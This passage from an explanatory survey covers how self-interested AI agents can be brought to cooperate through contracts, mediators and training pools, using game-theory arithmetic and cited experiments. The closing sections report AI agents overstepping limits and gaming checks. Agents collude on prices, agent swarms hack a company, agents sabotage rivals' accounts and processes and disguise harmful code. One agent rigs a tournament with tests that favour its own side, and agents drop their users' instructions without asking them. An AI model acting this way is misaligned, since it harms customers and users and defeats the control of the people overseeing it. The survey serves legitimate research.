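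If players can see each other's moves, payoff noise doesn't disturb the relation, because the noise averages out over a long game. But it makes it harder for a partner to learn that cooperating raises its payoff. Suppose a learner compares 25 rounds of cooperating with 25 rounds of defecting, and its payoff per round has a standard deviation of 2 in each case. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, the true gain from cooperating is 0.91 per round, and the learner gets the sign wrong about 5% of the time. With a factor of 30, the gain is 0.11, and the learner gets the sign wrong 42% of the time. An extortioner in a noisy game therefore has to leave its partner a gain large enough to notice.

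Weis and colleagues didn't add noise to the payoffs or make agents misread moves. Their agents faced partners that moved at random, but the agents always saw those moves correctly. Noise might weaken mutual extortion, because agents that adapt less reliably are harder to shape.

### How much depends on the pool

The experiments compared two pools, one in which half the games were against fixed strategies and one with no fixed strategies. They don't show how small the share of games against fixed strategies can be before cooperation disappears.

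The kinds of strategies in the pool should matter too. If every fixed partner ignored the agent's actions, defection would always be the best reply. Agents would then have no reason to adapt within a game, and on Weis and colleagues' account, another learner would have nothing to extort. Drawing probabilities at random avoids this, but it also produces many strategies that cooperate without demanding cooperation in return. Trained agents mostly defected against partners that didn't play something like tit-for-tat, so mixed-pool training doesn't stop agents from exploiting partners that never retaliate.

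Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, argue that tournament results against a small, somewhat arbitrary set of opponents may not generalise. This is another reason for caution, because the fixed strategies here, though varied, all remember only one round. None can count past defections or forgive only the first of two.

It is also unclear whether the result extends to other games. Extortion isn't confined to the prisoner's dilemma, since *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) derives strategies of the same family for four two-player games. But Weis and colleagues tested mixed-pool training only in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with a fixed length of 100 rounds. They chose 100 rounds to approximate an endless game for small networks. A more capable agent could count the rounds and learn to defect near the end, which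 might also undermine cooperation in earlier rounds.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied material, but they didn't test any. Piche and colleagues trained language models against earlier versions of themselves, which wasn't enough to make them cooperate. However, those versions came from the same training run and may have differed much less than randomly drawn strategies do. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the mixed-pool result or a test of it with language models.

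## Contracts and mediators that language-model agents vote on

Weis and colleagues changed which partners agents learn from. A designer can instead leave the agents selfish and let them change the game by agreement. With a contract, agents agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves. With a mediator, they can let a program choose their moves according to a plan they all know beforehand.

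### A payment for defecting

Suppose Row and Column sign a contract under which any player who defects pays 3 to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A cooperator now gets 3 whatever its partner does, while a defector gets 2 or 1, so cooperation is the better reply to either move. The payment has to exceed 2, the amount a player would otherwise gain by exploiting a cooperator. When both players cooperate, nobody pays.

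Now suppose that whoever enforces the contract misreports each move with probability e. A cooperator pays t with probability e and a defector pays t with probability 1 − e, so defecting raises a player's expected payment by t(1 − 2e). What it receives depends only on the report of its partner's move. Cooperation is therefore the better reply if

t(1 − 2e) > 2.

An error rate of 10% raises the minimum payment from 2 to 2.5, and a rate of 25% raises it to 4. At 50% the reports contain no information, so no payment works. A payment of 3 is enough as long as fewer than one report in six is wrong.

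A mistaken payment moves payoff from one player to the other without reducing the total, whereas retaliation between tit-for-tat players does reduce it. Two cooperators who are equally likely to face false reports still average 3 each, although their payoffs vary more from round to round. If the errors all fall on one player, that player loses payoff to the other. When the enforcer misreports 20% of Row's cooperative moves and makes no other mistakes, Row averages 2.4 and Column 3.6. Both still do better than the 1 they would each get without the contract.

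### What each player has to compare

Each player decides whether to sign by comparing its own payoff under the contract (here 3) with its payoff without it (here 1). As with any rule that requires everyone to accept, nobody has to compare Row's gain with Column's.

Setting the payment is harder when payoffs have no common unit. Suppose a trainer subtracts 3 from Row's recorded payoff and adds 3 to Column's. If Row's numbers are ten times larger, the contract fails because Row gains 20 by exploiting Column and loses only 3. The players need a currency they both value. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.5 to Row and 0.1 to Column, each measured on that player's own scale. A payment above $4 deters Row and one above $20 deters Column, so a $21 payment deters both. Each minimum depends only on that player's own payoffs.

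With a currency, agents can also reach agreements that one of them would otherwise veto. If Row is already exploiting Column, moving to mutual cooperation lowers Row's payoff by 2 and raises Column's by 3, so Column can offer Row a payment worth 2.5 on both scales. Row then gets 5.5 and Column gets 0.5, so both accept.

A mediator can produce cooperation without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by moving for itself. If Column moves for itself, Row gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, whatever unit the payoffs are measured in. The mediator must control the moves of players who delegate, but it doesn't need reports about who defected.

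### Reinforcement learners that sign contracts

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) trained agents in games where they could sign contracts. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. The contracts transfer reward directly from one agent to another, so this method requires comparable payoffs.

The researchers prove that if contracts can include any payments the proposer needs, every equilibrium in which agents respond optimally at each stage has the highest possible total payoff. But the proposer takes the whole gain. In our example, Row could add a clause that makes Column pay 2 on signing. Column would end up with 1, the same as without a contract, and Row with 5. Measurement noise would weaken Row's position. If Column estimates its gain with the error of 0.28 that we calculated earlier, then half the time it rejects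 an offer that gives it no gain. Row then does best by leaving Column a gain of about 0.5.

The theorem also assumes a single proposer. When several agents can propose contracts, one may use its own contract to raise the payoff it would get from rejecting another agent's, and the total payoff can fall short of the maximum.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs each. They designed the contracts by hand and left one number for the agents to choose. In Cleanup, that number is the reward, up to 0.2, that an agent receives from the others for each piece of waste it removes. In Harvest, it is the reward, up to 10, that an agent loses for eating an apple with few other apples nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay, while each car in front of it loses only 1. The cars have no reason to make way, but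 the ambulance can compensate them from the reward it saves by arriving sooner.

An agent can't judge a contract until it knows how everyone will behave under it. The training method, MOCA, therefore has two stages. Agents first learn to play under randomly drawn contracts. The trainer then freezes this behaviour and teaches the agents which contracts to propose and accept.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total payoff in groups of every size. Agents that could give each other gifts but couldn't commit to them in advance ended up at a poor equilibrium, as selfish agents did. In Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, MOCA matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total payoff, except in Harvest with two agents, who had enough space to avoid competing. The controller can do worse because it has to search through all combinations of the agents'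 moves.

These results don't fully test unanimous acceptance. To help agents explore more contracts, the second stage of training counted responses from only some of the agents other than the proposer, two in the main results. In a group of eight, a contract could therefore pass during training even if five agents would have rejected it.

### CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let language models write the contracts themselves. It tested existing models without training them, so the results show how the models respond to a mechanism, not what they would learn under one. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-30B. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and didn't name the games.

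The models played four social dilemmas.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This is the usual game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.
- **Public goods game.** Three players choose whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally.

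Agents agree on a contract or mediator in three steps.

1. Every agent writes a proposal.
2. Every agent votes for all the proposals it approves of. The one with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. Every agent decides whether to sign the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. A contract takes effect only if all sign.

The agents here vote on a complete set of rules and then play under it once, whereas Klein and colleagues' negotiators voted on one clause at a time.

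The researchers compared contracts and mediators with two other mechanisms. In the first, agents played the same partner repeatedly. In the second, they changed partners each round and saw the new partner's recent history. One version of the second mechanism also showed them the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

In the table below, a score of 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the average when everyone cooperates. We calculated the scores for each game from the published payoffs.

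| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer histories | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
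| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Contracts have the highest average almost entirely because of the public goods game, and mediators did about as well in the other three games. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If we draw models at random with repeats allowed, 56% of pairs include at least one of the two, compared with 70% of groups of three.

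One good proposal was often enough, because everyone played under the winning contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did. In the trust game, only 50 to 67% of the proposals from most models would have done so. Agents usually accepted the winning contract.

The right to refuse a contract protects an agent only if the agent can foresee how the contract will affect its payoff. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each agent gets when all defect. This estimate is very uncertain, with a reported error of 0.62. But Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude could be too generous under contracts. Other models averaged more than the 1.5 points each agent gets under full cooperation, so some agents evidently gained from payments by others.

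The researchers also simulated users repeatedly switching to models with higher payoffs. The average score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. The switching changed only how common each model was. A model trained on its own payoff might instead learn to write contracts that favour it, as the proposer does in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem.

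The mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation in theory either. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. But everyone rejecting the contract and defecting also remains an equilibrium, since a player who expects the others to reject it loses nothing by rejecting it too.

### A market where contracts did worse than talk

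Contracts were less successful when agents needed a new one for every trade. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market with 18 agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. In a trade, an agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own.

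The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules, all of which let agents send messages. The researchers added programs that always cheated: 4 after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The next table shows the total payoff of an average honest agent.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no cheaters | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheaters | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
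| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |

The agents voted once on the mediator's rules and could then use the mediator for any trade at no charge. If both partners delegated to it, neither could cheat. The agents used it for 58% of trades.

Agents had to propose, sign and fulfil each contract, with a fixed penalty of 6 for breaking it. They rejected or ignored 30% of the 4,817 contracts, and broke 21% of those that came due. With contracts they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. Ng and Shen argue that contracts added work without helping agents who would have been honest anyway. The fixed penalty may also have mattered, because it does less to deter cheating on a large trade than on a small one.

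Contracts look better when the results are broken down by period than they do in the total. They reduced honest agents' payoffs the most before there were any cheaters. As cheaters arrived, payoffs fell in the market with only messages but rose slightly in the market with contracts. By the end, payoffs were marginally higher with contracts.

Each set of rules was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance. In a later test, the researchers replaced the simple cheaters with language models instructed to sabotage the mediated market. Honest agents' payoffs rose by 14% with the first version of these saboteurs and fell by 13% with the most damaging of six versions. Since a failed attack can be followed by a 14% gain, we can't conclude much from the 7% gap between contracts and messages. The mediator's 29% lead over messages is more convincing, but that experiment also needs to be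 repeated.

The most damaging attackers mentioned real trades that honest agents could check and added false, uncheckable claims about a partner's motives. They also flooded agents with tempting offers. A mediator can guarantee delivery once two agents agree to trade, but it can't stop lies that keep them from trading.

### Where consent fails

An agent's signature shows only that it prefers the contract to what it would get without one, which may be bad. As with disagreement points in bargaining, a player can profit by making the other player's no-contract outcome worse. If Row could cut Column's no-contract payoff from 1 to 0, it could raise the payment it demands from Column for signing from 2 to 3 and keep the entire total of 6.

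Players can also exaggerate what they need. If Row and Column each claim they won't sign for less than 4, no contract can satisfy both, because mutual cooperation gives them only 6 in total. They then get 1 each. An approval vote gives agents several proposals to choose from, but any agent can still refuse to sign the winning proposal.

People outside an agreement have no vote on it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. Given a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through public listings. Every seller would approve such an agreement, because the customers pay for it. Tewolde and colleagues warn that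 methods for promoting cooperation can also promote collusion. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts a real case in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

Finally, someone has to enforce the agreement, because without enforcement defection remains the better reply. In CoopEval and in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, the software makes the payments automatically, so an agent can't keep what it owes. If an enforcer instead has to collect our payment of 3 from a defector and sometimes fails, it must succeed more than two-thirds of the time to deter exploitation, or more than five-sixths of the time if 10% of moves are misreported.

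### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also studied agents that had no contract, mediator or vote. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each had instructions to rewrite a program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The experiment lasted up to four hours and had 120 episodes per model.

Only one language could win, and if the fight left the program unusable, all three agents could lose. Agents running on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

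How the conflicts ended varied widely by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict was never settled. In other episodes, all but one agent gave up. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours.

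In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview that ended in a truce, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner. In many of the episodes that ended well, agents removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

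Agents without an agreed mechanism can therefore create one themselves, but whether they do depends heavily on the model, and they may do damage first. The experiment doesn't show how much a ready-made mechanism would have helped, because it had no version with a contract or mediator. All three agents were also copies of one model, which may make a truce easier or harder than it would be between agents running different models. Similar agents don't always cooperate, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication where Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

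In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep the program in whichever language ran best. In one of them, the agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents voluntarily gave up their own instructions, though nobody had asked the users who gave those instructions.
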